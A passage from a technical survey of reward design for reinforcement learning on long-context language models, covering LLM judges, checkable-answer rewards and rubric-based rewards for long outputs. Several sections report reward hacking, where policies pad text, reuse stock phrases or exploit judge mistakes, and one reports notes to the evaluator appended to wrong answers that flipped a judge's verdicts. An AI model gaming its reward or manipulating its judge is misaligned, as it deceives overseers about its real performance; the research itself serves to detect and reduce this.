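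| Long | 72.6 | 55.6 | 7.24 | 69.2 | 59.7 | 7.58 |
| Both | 73.0 | 57.3 | 7.51 | 70.2 | 58.7 | 7.61 |

Models trained on both short and long data did about as well on short conversations (MT-Bench) as models trained on short data alone. They also did better on long tasks than models trained on long data alone, except for a 1-point drop for GLM on LongBench.

The table is also relevant to the Qwen Team's claim that short preferences carry over. Short data alone produced about 30% to 80% of the gain from long data, depending on the model and the test. The short pairs also differed in their prompts and scorer, but the pattern resembles SoLoPO's results in that much of the benefit carried over and long data added more.

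LongReward tested inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and it used DPO rather than online RL. Online RL would be much more demanding, because scoring each answer takes tens of calls to the judge. At 30 calls per answer, the 102,400 rollouts in Xu and colleagues' 4B run would have needed about 3 million calls. Developers could reduce the number of calls by extracting the relevant facts once per question and reusing them for every answer in the group.

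### Judges in 2026

General-purpose models have become much better at this kind of judging. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) retested 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench in November 2026, with inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The judges included Jev and Kev-4B, "decision models" that return probabilities for predefined answers without writing text. The table's columns for separate lengths exclude 27 pairs that were too long for Kev-4B. This left only nine pairs in the 64,000-token group, so the table omits that group.

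| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | All 243 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 70.8 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 |

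GPT-5.6's accuracy barely depends on input length, so the best judges no longer fall to chance at 4,000 tokens. The smaller decision models still get less accurate as inputs grow. Over all 243 pairs, sampling error alone could move GPT-5.6's score by about 5 points either way. Errors in the reference rankings may also limit how high any judge can score. Opus 5.5 chose the right answer in almost 95% of pairs on JudgeBench, which tests judging correctness on short inputs, but in only about 80% here, even at 4,000 tokens.

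Unusable verdicts still distort such scores. The decision model d1-ultra scored 45.9% overall, but its context window held only 32,000 tokens and the service rejected most of the longest inputs. It scored 73.8% on the pairs it could process.

A judge may score well on pairs without using the document. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) argues that researchers still don't know how much LLM judges rely on the information supplied to them, and cites a 2025 test in which the best judge, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55%. During RL, the policy might also learn to write text that sways the judge. Subramanian tested such text on short inputs by adding a note to the evaluator at the end of wrong answers. The note reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts from GPT-5.6, Haiku and Opus, but 49% of those from Mercury-Decide, a decision model that had otherwise done well.

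Judges can also search the document more selectively than LongReward does. Dou and colleagues built an agent that checks directly against the source documents whether a legal summary covers the important facts. It used at least 36% fewer tokens than reading everything at once or chunk by chunk, with competitive accuracy.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using judges in RL on long inputs. For some of the tasks used to train Beam, which accepts a million tokens, Reflection AI packed up to 40 documents on one topic into a single input and used two judges. One checked whether the response addressed every part of the request, using a reference answer as a guide, and the other checked whether the documents supported every claim. But Reflection AI found that judges became less reliable as inputs grew, so it built other long tasks whose answers a program could verify.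 Xu and colleagues also used a judge for some of their long-input RL, but it only had to compare the model's final answer with a known one, so it did not need the document.

Reflection AI still used short prompts to train for general helpfulness. It took open-ended questions and cut each conversation to the first user message. A generative reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer on nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone. The reward model needed regular attention even on these prompts. In the first version of the recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model's weaknesses.

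The scarcity that the Qwen Team described in 2024 has therefore eased mainly for faithfulness, where a judge can check one claim at a time. It remains for broader preferences about long documents, such as whether a summary emphasises the right things, because people still have to set the standard. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) test judges on long outputs, which raise different problems from long inputs.

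Reflection AI's labelling shows how much human work a standard for long documents would take. It collected new human comparisons every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts with five annotators per pair, partly because people's priorities shifted from thorough coverage towards focus as the model improved. If 250 such prompts each came with a 100,000-token document, the annotators would need 6,250 hours just to read the documents, which is two weeks of full-time work for 78 people.

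## Whether checkable answers can replace reward models

Developers can avoid most of this reading by asking questions whose answers they already know. For example, a program can score an answer about a contract's notice period by comparing it with "60 days", without anyone having to read the contract. Most of the long-input RL described so far uses a verifiable reward of this kind.

Comparing a model's answer with the known answer can take some care. QwenLong-L1 counted an answer as right if a text match or an LLM judge accepted it, since "sixty days" and "60 days" are equally correct. Xu and colleagues mostly scored answers by the share of the known answer's words they contained. But a model could get full marks for "Which of these players was youngest when he won his first championship?" by naming every player, so they used an LLM judge for questions like that.

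### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose a model must choose whether a notice period is 30, 60, 90 or 120 days, and it writes eight answers. In one, it traces the period to the amendment and correctly answers 60. In another, it stops after the first page and guesses 60. The other six answers are 30. GRPO gives both correct answers an advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces the lucky guess as strongly as the careful reading. If the model found the amendment but misread it in one of the six wrong answers, that answer gets −0.58, the same as the five in which it never looked for the amendment.

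Memorized facts cause the same problem. A model may have been trained on enough about a famous novel or a large company to answer without the text. QwenLong-L1.5's filter removes many such questions but doesn't prevent guessing.

Lucky guesses matter less over many groups if reading succeeds more often than guessing. If careful reading succeeds 80% of the time and guessing 25%, RL will favour reading. But a policy that usually finds only part of the evidence may do no better by reading than by guessing, in which case RL won't favour reading.

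### Why the signal for finding evidence can vanish

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, put this argument into mathematical form. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, divides a document into chunks and splits the model's task in two. The model first selects a set of chunks $Z$ and then answers the question. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- There is a set $G$ of essential chunks, and the expected score depends only on which of them the model selects. It equals $\mu_0+f(Z\cap G)$, where $\mu_0$ is the expected score without any essential chunk, and $f$ never falls when the model adds one.
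- Each chunk $j$ has its own adjustable number $s_j$, which raises or lowers the probability $p_j$ that the model selects it.
- Adding chunk $j$ never raises the expected score by more than $\bar\delta_j$.

The central step is short if the model selects each chunk independently. Let $z_j$ be 1 if the model selects chunk $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=p_j\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid z_j=1]+(1-p_j)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid z_j=0]$$

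Changing $s_j$ affects only $p_j$, which is a logistic function of $s_j$ and so has the slope $p_j(1-p_j)$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s_j}=p_j(1-p_j)\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid z_j=0]\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the average gain from adding chunk $j$ to the other chunks the model has selected. This gain is zero unless those other chunks make chunk $j$ useful. If $\mathcal{E}_j$ is the event that they do,

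$$0\le\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s_j}\le p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar\delta_j\,\Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$$

The last factor can be tiny. Suppose a question needs four chunks and the expected score rises from 0 to 1 only when the model has all four. If the model selects each with a probability of 10%, it has the other three only once in 1,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore add a reward $\alpha_j$ for each essential chunk the model selects, whatever it answers. This adds $\alpha_j\,p_j(1-p_j)$ to the gradient, which doesn't depend on the other chunks. With $\alpha_j$ at 1, the two gradients compare as follows:

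| Chance of selecting each chunk | Gradient from the answer | Gradient from the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.066 | 0.09 |

The added reward matters only when a question needs several pieces of evidence. If one chunk is enough, $\Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$ is 1 and rewarding the answer alone gives an equally strong signal. The added reward matters most at the start of training, while the model is still bad at finding evidence.

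GRPO compensates a little, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantage of a rare success, but this only helps when a group contains a success. If the model has a 10% chance of selecting each of the four chunks, it selects all four once in 10,000 attempts, or about once in 1,250 groups of eight.

The bound is less general than Chen and colleagues state. They apply it to models whose choices of chunks depend on one another, but their proof drops a term that is zero only when the choices are independent. Suppose the model selects all four chunks together 10% of the time and otherwise selects none of them. The gradient from the answer is then 0.09, ten times the bound. Real models probably fall between independence and this extreme, since a model that has found one clause about notice is more likely to look for others. The signal could still vanish as the argument describes,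 but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### LongRLVR's reward for selecting passages

Chen and colleagues collected 46,000 books, scientific papers and code repositories, each 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long, and cut each into 64 chunks. A large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote questions about groups of related chunks and listed the chunks needed to answer each question. The same model rated the questions, and the researchers kept each document's highest-rated question if it scored at least 9 out of 10. During RL, the policy lists the chunks it selects as relevant before it answers.

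A reward for the share of essential chunks found would be easy to exploit, because the policy could list all 64. The researchers therefore combined recall $R$, the share of essential chunks that the policy lists, with precision $P$, the share of its listed chunks that are essential:

$$F=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

This formula gives more weight to recall. The total reward is $r+0.1F+0.9\,rF$, where $r$ is the score for the answer. For a question with four essential chunks, it works out like this:

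| Chunks listed | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five, including three essential ones | 1.71 | 0.07 |
| All 64 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| None of the essential ones | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A lucky guess now scores lower than a right answer with evidence. Even the 0.07 for a wrong answer can have a large effect, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. If all eight answers are wrong and two of them list useful chunks, those two get +1.73, the same as two right answers would get under an ordinary reward.

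The table compares this reward with answer-only RL on the same questions. The first column of scores comes from RULER's question-answering tasks. LongReason is a multiple-choice test of reasoning over long inputs.

| Model | Training | RULER questions | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
| | Answer only | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| | LongRLVR | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
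| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | None | 65.0 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| | Answer only | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
| | LongRLVR | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | None | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
| | Answer only | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| | LongRLVR | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

Adding the passage reward to answer-only RL raised LongBench v2 scores by 3.8 to 6.7 points, or roughly 19 to 34 of the 503 questions. During answer-only training, the share of essential chunks that the policy listed soon stopped rising and the answer scores levelled off too, as the theorem would predict. With only the passage reward, the 7B model's LongBench v2 score rose quickly at first and then declined.

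Surprisingly, answer-only RL lowered the 14B model's scores on all three tests, whereas LoongRL and QwenLong-L1 gained from rewards based on answers alone. Something about these questions or models must have made answer-only RL work worse than usual.

The main drawback of LongRLVR is that every question needs labelled evidence. A model chose these labels, and its choices are sometimes debatable. One published example asks why a civilisation in the novel *The Last American* disappeared, and lists four chunks as essential. Two of them describe the same ruinous climate, so a policy that skipped one could answer almost as well and still lose part of its reward.

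### Rewarding quotations without labelled evidence

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, replace the labels with a second model. The policy quotes from the document as it reasons, and a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B measures how much easier each quotation $s$ is to predict once it has the question $x$ and the document $c$:

$$r(s)=1-\frac{L(s\mid x,c)}{L(s)}$$

Here $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means more predictable text. If a sentence about the amendment has an $L$ of 3.0 on its own and 0.3 given the document, the quotation gets 0.9. A commonplace sentence might go from 1.0 to 0.6 and get only 0.4. The reward includes the average over all quotations, along with 2 for a right answer.

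One objection is that almost any unusual sentence becomes predictable when the frozen model can copy it from the document, even if it is irrelevant. Yu and colleagues tested this with documents that contained two random identifiers. The identifier the question asked about always scored higher, and the order reversed when they changed the question to ask about the other one. But irrelevant quotations can still earn positive scores, so a policy gains more by quoting something irrelevant than by quoting nothing.

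LongR's headline result is a gain of more than 9 points over the SFT models on LongBench v2. Its gain over answer-only RL was smaller, at 3.4 points with an 8B model and 5.0 with a 4B model. The 8B gain was 4.4 points when the answer-only model used the same instructions to quote, so the reward itself made the difference. These gains are close to LongRLVR's, although LongR trained on contexts of at most 32,000 tokens.

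The frozen verifier can be small, probably because recognising copied text is much easier than judging an answer. LongR's 8B policy scored 34.6 with a 1.7B verifier, 36.2 with a 4B verifier and 36.8 with a 32B verifier. But the verifier has to read the whole document, which checkable answers were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Putting removed paragraphs back

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove two, four, six or eight paragraphs from a long document, shuffle them, and have the policy put each one back in its place. The original document supplies the answer, so the method needs no separate questions or known answers.

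The reward is the share of gaps that the policy fills correctly, provided it uses every paragraph exactly once. If the right order is B, A, D, C, then B, A, C, D scores 0.5, and B, A, D, D scores 0. A random order gets one gap right on average, so guessing scores 0.25 with four gaps and 0.125 with eight. Qwen2.5-7B-1M did much worse when only a perfect order earned a reward, but this made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B.

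The researchers trained both models on 14,000 documents averaging 49,000 tokens. Qwen's average on a selection of RULER tasks rose from 68.9 to 72.2, and Llama's from 58.8 to 67.1. On the more realistic questions in LongBench v2, the trained models scored 33.8 and 30.4, barely different from the 33.0 and 30.4 that Chen and colleagues had measured for the untrained versions. Neighbouring sentences may often be enough to place a paragraph, in which case the task gives little practice at combining distant evidence.

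### A different metric for each task

Some tasks have a known answer, but responses to them can't simply be marked right or wrong. Suppose a model has to list the five clauses that mention penalties, and it lists three of them plus one wrong clause. Exact-match scoring would give this response zero. The F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, would be 0.67.

*GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to nine kinds of task, with 22,965 examples in total and inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Its scoring methods include exact match for retrieving a single fact, F1 for exhaustive lists, a ranking metric for ordered lists, and, for calculations, a program that recognises equivalent expressions. Like QwenLong-L1.5's developers, the researchers tested a way of adjusting for differences between tasks. Theirs also gave more weight to rare successes, but it raised the average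 score by only 0.8 points.

The data had a much larger effect. With ordinary GRPO, it raised the average score on six long-context benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 60.1 to 69.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Training on QwenLong-L1.5's questions with the same algorithm raised the averages to 56.1 and 67.2.

More than half of the gain at each size came from one retrieval benchmark, MRCR, on which the 30B model's score rose from 41.6 to 81.6. Lv and colleagues had noticed that an earlier version of their data improved MRCR scores little, so they added examples to train the missing skill. Without MRCR, the 30B model's average is almost the same with either set of questions (67.4 and 67.3), and the lead at 4B shrinks to 2 points.

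The results also don't show that the variety of metrics helped, because the comparison changed both the questions and the metrics. More than 90% of the examples use the four most common metrics. Only 120 are summaries, which the researchers score with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric.

### Turning web research into long questions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces*, get their long inputs from an agent that searches the web to research questions with known answers. The agent sees mostly search snippets and short summaries of web pages. The researchers replace these with the full pages, which produces inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. They then ask the model the original question without giving it any tools.

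These inputs contain realistic distractions because the agent collected pages that looked relevant but weren't. Failed attempts are an especially useful source of distractions, but they may lack the evidence for the right answer, so the researchers add the snippets and summaries from a successful attempt at the same question. They report that training on these augmented failures worked better than training on successful attempts alone. The method relies on the successful attempt having found enough evidence, which it may not have if the agent already knew the answer.

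The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. After this stage, the model returns to RL on web research. The reported average gains over ordinary web-research RL are about 7.3% on three research benchmarks and about 13.5% on three long-context ones. These are relative gains, so 7.3% would turn a score of 40 into about 43.

### Whether better questions make extra rewards unnecessary

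In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (June 2026), Xu and colleagues argue that a varied set of questions can do the job without any reward for finding evidence. They built eight datasets with 14,069 questions in total, and limited inputs to 64,000 tokens. The datasets fall into three groups:

- Retrieval questions avoid matching keywords. The text might say that Alice loves the texture of salmon, and the question asks who enjoys eating fish.
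- Multi-evidence questions combine facts from several places, for instance by comparing the ages at which players won their first championships.
- Reasoning questions are hard maths problems rewritten as stories, with the necessary numbers scattered through an unrelated document.

The researchers kept only questions that a 30B model got right in some attempts but not all. They then ran GRPO with the same settings on their own questions and on two earlier sets. The scores are averages over seven long-context benchmarks.

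| Training questions | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 49.9 | 61.8 |
| QwenLong-L1's | 55.1 | 49.1 | 64.0 |
| LoongRL's KeyChain | 58.0 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| Xu and colleagues' | 60.6 | 53.1 | 68.2 |

The choice of questions matters, and the gains extended to texts longer than those used in training. On LongBench v2, the 4B model improved by 8.6 points on texts of up to 64,000 tokens and by 6.9 points on texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens. Training an agent on the same questions raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 27 to 34. However, some of the test material was familiar, because the researchers modelled their maths questions on LongReason, the test where the 4B model made its largest gain.

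The evidence that variety helps is weaker than the evidence that good questions do. In shorter runs of 50 updates, the 4B model scored 57.6 when trained on the full mixture, 57.5 on retrieval and reasoning questions without the multi-evidence group, and 56.9 on reasoning questions alone, so most of the gain came from the reasoning questions.

Xu and colleagues also tried adding a reward from DeepSeek-V3.2, which judged whether the model's reasoning was coherent and used the retrieved information correctly. The model's average score fell from 57.6 to 56.3. But the judge had no labelled evidence, so it could reward a plausible account of the wrong passages. LongRLVR's reward depends on those labels, so this experiment doesn't test it.

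The two findings are compatible for another reason. Chen and colleagues' theorem is about questions that the model almost never gets right, and Xu and colleagues removed most of those before training. Removing them makes sense with an answer-only reward, but LongRLVR's reward can still provide a signal on them. Chen and colleagues also found that removing hard questions cut the 7B model's LongBench v2 score from 38.6 to 35.8. A passage reward may therefore be most useful for the questions that Xu and colleagues removed.

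Xu and colleagues' results count against the broader claim that RL fails on long inputs when it rewards only the answer. Their 4B model's score on LongBench v2 rose from 40.6 to 47.6 with no reward for evidence, while the score of Chen and colleagues' 14B model rose from 40.2 to 46.5 with one. The 4B model had already learned to reason at length, which may have helped it find evidence often enough to learn from the answer reward.

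Extra rewards can still help when the questions are good. LongRLVR and LongR both beat answer-only RL on the same questions. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, separated the effect of the data from that of the objective more directly. Its method, ContextRL, shows the model a question, an answer and two nearly identical contexts, and trains it to pick the context that supports the answer. Adding 1,000 such pairs from coding agents' records to ordinary RL raised the average score on five benchmarks by 1.5 points for one 8B model and 3.2 for another. Using the same pairs as ordinary RL examples added almost nothing.

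The obvious next experiment is to add LongRLVR's reward to Xu and colleagues' questions. Several of the datasets would be easy to label because the researchers placed the evidence in the text themselves.

### What a correct answer doesn't measure

All these results concern accuracy. OpenAI trained its 2022 reward models on people's rankings of whole answers, which can also reflect honesty, tact and concern about harm. A program that checks whether an answer contains "60 days" doesn't measure these qualities.

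Rewarding only correct answers can encourage bluffing. Suppose the model can't find the notice period in a document. Admitting this scores zero, while picking one of four options at random scores 0.25 on average, so RL favours the guess. Developers could subtract a third of a point for each wrong answer, which would reduce the average score for random guessing to zero. They could also include questions that the document doesn't answer and reward the model for pointing this out. These changes would make one part of honesty checkable, but they wouldn't reveal whether the model had exaggerated its confidence or hidden that it skipped an appendix.

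Tact is harder to check. If a patient asks what a long medical record means, a kind answer and a brutal one may contain the same diagnosis and earn the same score. With harmful requests, the score can reward the wrong response. Someone might paste in two years of a former partner's messages and ask where she will be on Friday evening. If the messages contain the answer, a model gets full marks for finding it and none for refusing, although people comparing the two responses should prefer the refusal. A developer who relies on checkable answers for long inputs therefore still needs preference training, which remains easiest to do on short prompts.

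## How to reward long outputs

The open Qwen2.5-1M models can read a million tokens, about 750,000 words, but the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* gives their maximum output as 8K tokens, about 6,000 words. The Qwen Team's short preference pairs, at up to 8,192 tokens, could therefore be about as long as the models' longest outputs. Newer models can write much more. OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists the GPT-5.6 models with a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, about 96,000 words.

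Even with a one-line prompt, a user can request a 50-page report. How hard a long output is to score depends on the task. A long maths solution takes time to generate, but a program can check its final number. A report, story or plan has no final answer to check, so the grader has to judge the whole text.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* shows how much a reference answer helps LLM judges grade long outputs. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, compares LLM judges with human experts on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. In one task, the judge decides whether a long analysis reached the right answer. In another, it picks the better of two pieces of creative writing. Texts in both tasks average between 3,000 and 3,600 tokens. Without a reference answer, judges matched the experts on 55% of the analyses and 58% of the creative writing pairs. With a reference answer,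 they matched the experts on 82% of the analyses, but creative writing has no reference answer.

### Why long texts are hard to score

If a 10,000-word report has one excellent chapter and one that is wrong, GRPO makes both more likely or both less likely, because every token gets the same advantage. A judge model can also give a high score to a response with a serious fault. In one LongJudgeBench case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covered general use of the software and only a few sentences addressed the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

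Judges also tend to give different long texts the same score. *Long-form RewardBench* reports that general-purpose models did much worse when they scored responses separately than when they picked the best of several, because of frequent ties. Ties leave GRPO with nothing to reinforce. *POLARIS* (2026), which describes RL on long stories, warns that scores can converge as training progresses. Its method adds human-written stories to keep the model improving.

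Another difficulty is that errors may be thousands of words apart. *Long-form RewardBench* planted a single factual or safety error at different points in responses of different lengths. Whether a reward model noticed the error depended on where the error was. Response length also affected models that write out their verdicts, while those that output only a number were less affected. The best model in the main test chose the right response 74.9% of the time, although other LLMs had supplied most of the "right" choices.

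Judges also favour length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of decided comparisons, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. People have the same tendency, but it may be weaker. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 17.3% in LLM judges and 12.9% in people. These figures aren't pure error, because longer answers are sometimes better. But in RL, a policy will learn to add words whether or not they are useful, because they raise its score.

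### LongWriter-Zero's three rewards

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce outputs of up to 14,000 tokens. Training started from a base model without instruction tuning and used separate rewards for length, quality and structure.

For length, another model first estimated a suitable range of word counts for each prompt. If the range runs from $L$ to $U$ and $M$ is a maximum length, a text of $n$ words scores

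$$r=\begin{cases}n/L & \text{if } n<L\\ 1 & \text{if } L\le n\le U\\ (M-n)/(M-U) & \text{if } n>U\end{cases}$$

For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words. If $M$ were 10,000, a 1,000-word essay would score 0.37 and a 5,000-word essay would score 0.75, although each misses the range by 1,700 words. The reward therefore falls more slowly above the range than below it.

The quality score came from a reward model that the researchers built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on human comparisons of writing. The structure reward checked that the output consisted of a planning section followed by the finished text. It also penalised repetition, because otherwise the policy could reach the target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

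Adding the three scores directly would give the most influence to whichever varied most. Suppose two drafts score 1.0 and 0.5 for length but 0.2 and 0.3 for quality. The first draft wins by 1.2 to 0.8, mainly because the length scores are further apart. Wu and colleagues instead calculated a separate advantage for each reward and averaged the three:

$$A=\tfrac13\big(A_{\text{length}}+A_{\text{quality}}+A_{\text{structure}}\big)$$

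In the example, the first draft gets +1 for length and −1 for quality, and the second gets the reverse, so they tie. The drawback is that a trivial difference in quality can now count as much as a large difference in length.

The table shows scores on two writing tests. WritingBench uses a 10-point scale, and Arena-Write uses Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons.

| Model | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
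|---|---|---|
| SFT on long examples | 8.08 | 964 |
| RL without planning | 8.04 | 668 |
| RL with planning | 8.12 | 1221 |
| Extra pretraining, then RL with planning (LongWriter-Zero) | 8.69 | 1447 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 1343 |

LongWriter-Zero beat DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, on both tests. But RL without a planning section did no better than SFT on WritingBench and much worse on Arena-Write, so the three rewards weren't enough on their own. The extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, accounted for most of the improvement on WritingBench.

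The Arena-Write ratings may also overstate the model's quality. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which Wu and colleagues also used to build their quality reward, so the judge and the reward probably favour some of the same features. Only 40 of the 100 prompts asked for more than 2,000 words. However, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, LongWriter-Zero had a win rate of at least 62% against each of six other models. Human annotators also favoured it over the two of those models they compared it with, though they declared more ties.

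Wu and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The model began stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", reworded earlier passages to fill space, and inserted sophisticated-sounding terms where they added nothing. Stronger checks for repetition reduced these behaviors but didn't eliminate them.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists similar exploits that appeared during RL on creative writing, each with the penalty that the researchers' system added in response. By step 30, stories repeated the same confrontation with new villains, and by step 45 they continued through several epilogues. *UniCreative* (2026), however, reports that long stories tended to become too short and short pieces too long, so its reward includes a separate length term for each.

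### A worked rubric for a research report

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge can check one at a time. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 criteria written by people for 101 research questions, with weights from −5 to +5. Negative weights penalise faults such as false statements and irrelevant passages. The criteria also cover points that a user might not think to request, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. The best research agents at the time met less than 68% of the requirements on average.

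Suppose a town asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. A short rubric might look like this, with a judge marking each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| Compares lifetime costs, including batteries and chargers | +5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Explains how cold weather affects range | +3 | 1 | 3 |
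| Gives sources for its figures | +3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Relies on a subsidy that has ended | −4 | 1 | −4 |

The score is the total points divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is 8/16 = 0.50. Removing the false claim about the subsidy would raise it to 0.75. Completing the cost comparison and adding the missing sources would also raise it to 0.75, even if the false claim stayed in. Ten pages of padding would not lower the score, because no criterion covers padding.

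### Rubrics that change during training

Sharma and colleagues' benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question. At that rate, rubrics for 9,000 training questions would take about 250,000 hours. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on roughly 9,000 questions and used GPT-4.1 to write most of the rubrics. The agent searches the web and academic papers, then writes a long report with citations. GPT-4.1-mini scored each report using the formula above.

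Before training, the researchers searched for material on most of the questions and gave it to GPT-4.1 so that the rubrics could require specific facts. With this material, 56% of the criteria were specific, for example by naming the benchmarks a report should mention. Without it, only 22% were, and the rest were closer to "discusses benchmarks", which a report can satisfy with a vague sentence.

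The rubrics then changed during RL. At each step, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's latest reports on a question and proposed new criteria for strengths or faults that the existing ones missed. The system dropped any new criterion on which all the reports scored the same and kept those on which their scores varied most. The new criteria also helped to catch reward hacking. For instance, a report can get a high citation score by copying its sources word for word, and a new negative criterion can penalise this. In a small experiment on a single question, some responses included irrelevant Python code, but fewer did once the rubric penalised it.

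RL raised the agent's average on four benchmarks of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, a much more expensive system. The final run took 27,000 GPU-hours. A shorter experiment, with 500 updates and fixed rubrics, shows how much the criteria matter:

| Training | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
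| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Rubrics written without a search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Rubrics written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

All three kinds of rubric raised scores on ScholarQA, a test of scientific literature reviews whose questions resembled the training questions in this experiment. The general rubric lowered the other three scores, while with the search-based rubrics only the ResearchQA score fell by more than a fraction of a point. The full run raised all four scores, but it also used more varied questions, rubrics that changed during training, and many more updates.

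These benchmarks also use rubrics and LLM judges, so they don't measure how much readers would prefer the new reports. Shao and colleagues also found that the model with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks. They suspect that policies learn the preferences of the judge used in training.

### Agreement with experts

LLM judges are much better at checking individual criteria than at judging whole texts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders on criteria in medicine and science. The models had F1 scores between 79 and 81 against the human verdicts, about as high as agreement between people on similar tasks.

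When judging whole texts without a rubric or a reference, the judges in LongJudgeBench agreed with experts only 53% of the time on average. Rubrics raised agreement from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports and from 42% to 48% on another set, whose documents kept their original tables and layout. But rubrics made judges worse at assessing the content of scientific surveys. The best combination of judge and extra information reached 67% agreement overall.

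Some of these scores are below 50% because the benchmark counts unusable verdicts as wrong, along with ties unless the experts also saw a tie. But many of the judges were also inconsistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, contradicted itself on 62% of the creative-writing pairs when the researchers reversed the order of the texts. The study predates GPT-5.6, which did well at judging answers to long inputs, so newer judges may do better here too.

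### How policies exploit rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a policy learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 updates, they calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

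With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the bus example, a judge might credit the cost comparison when the report covers batteries but not chargers, infer a recommendation that the report never makes, or accept a general remark about winter as an explanation of how winter affects range.

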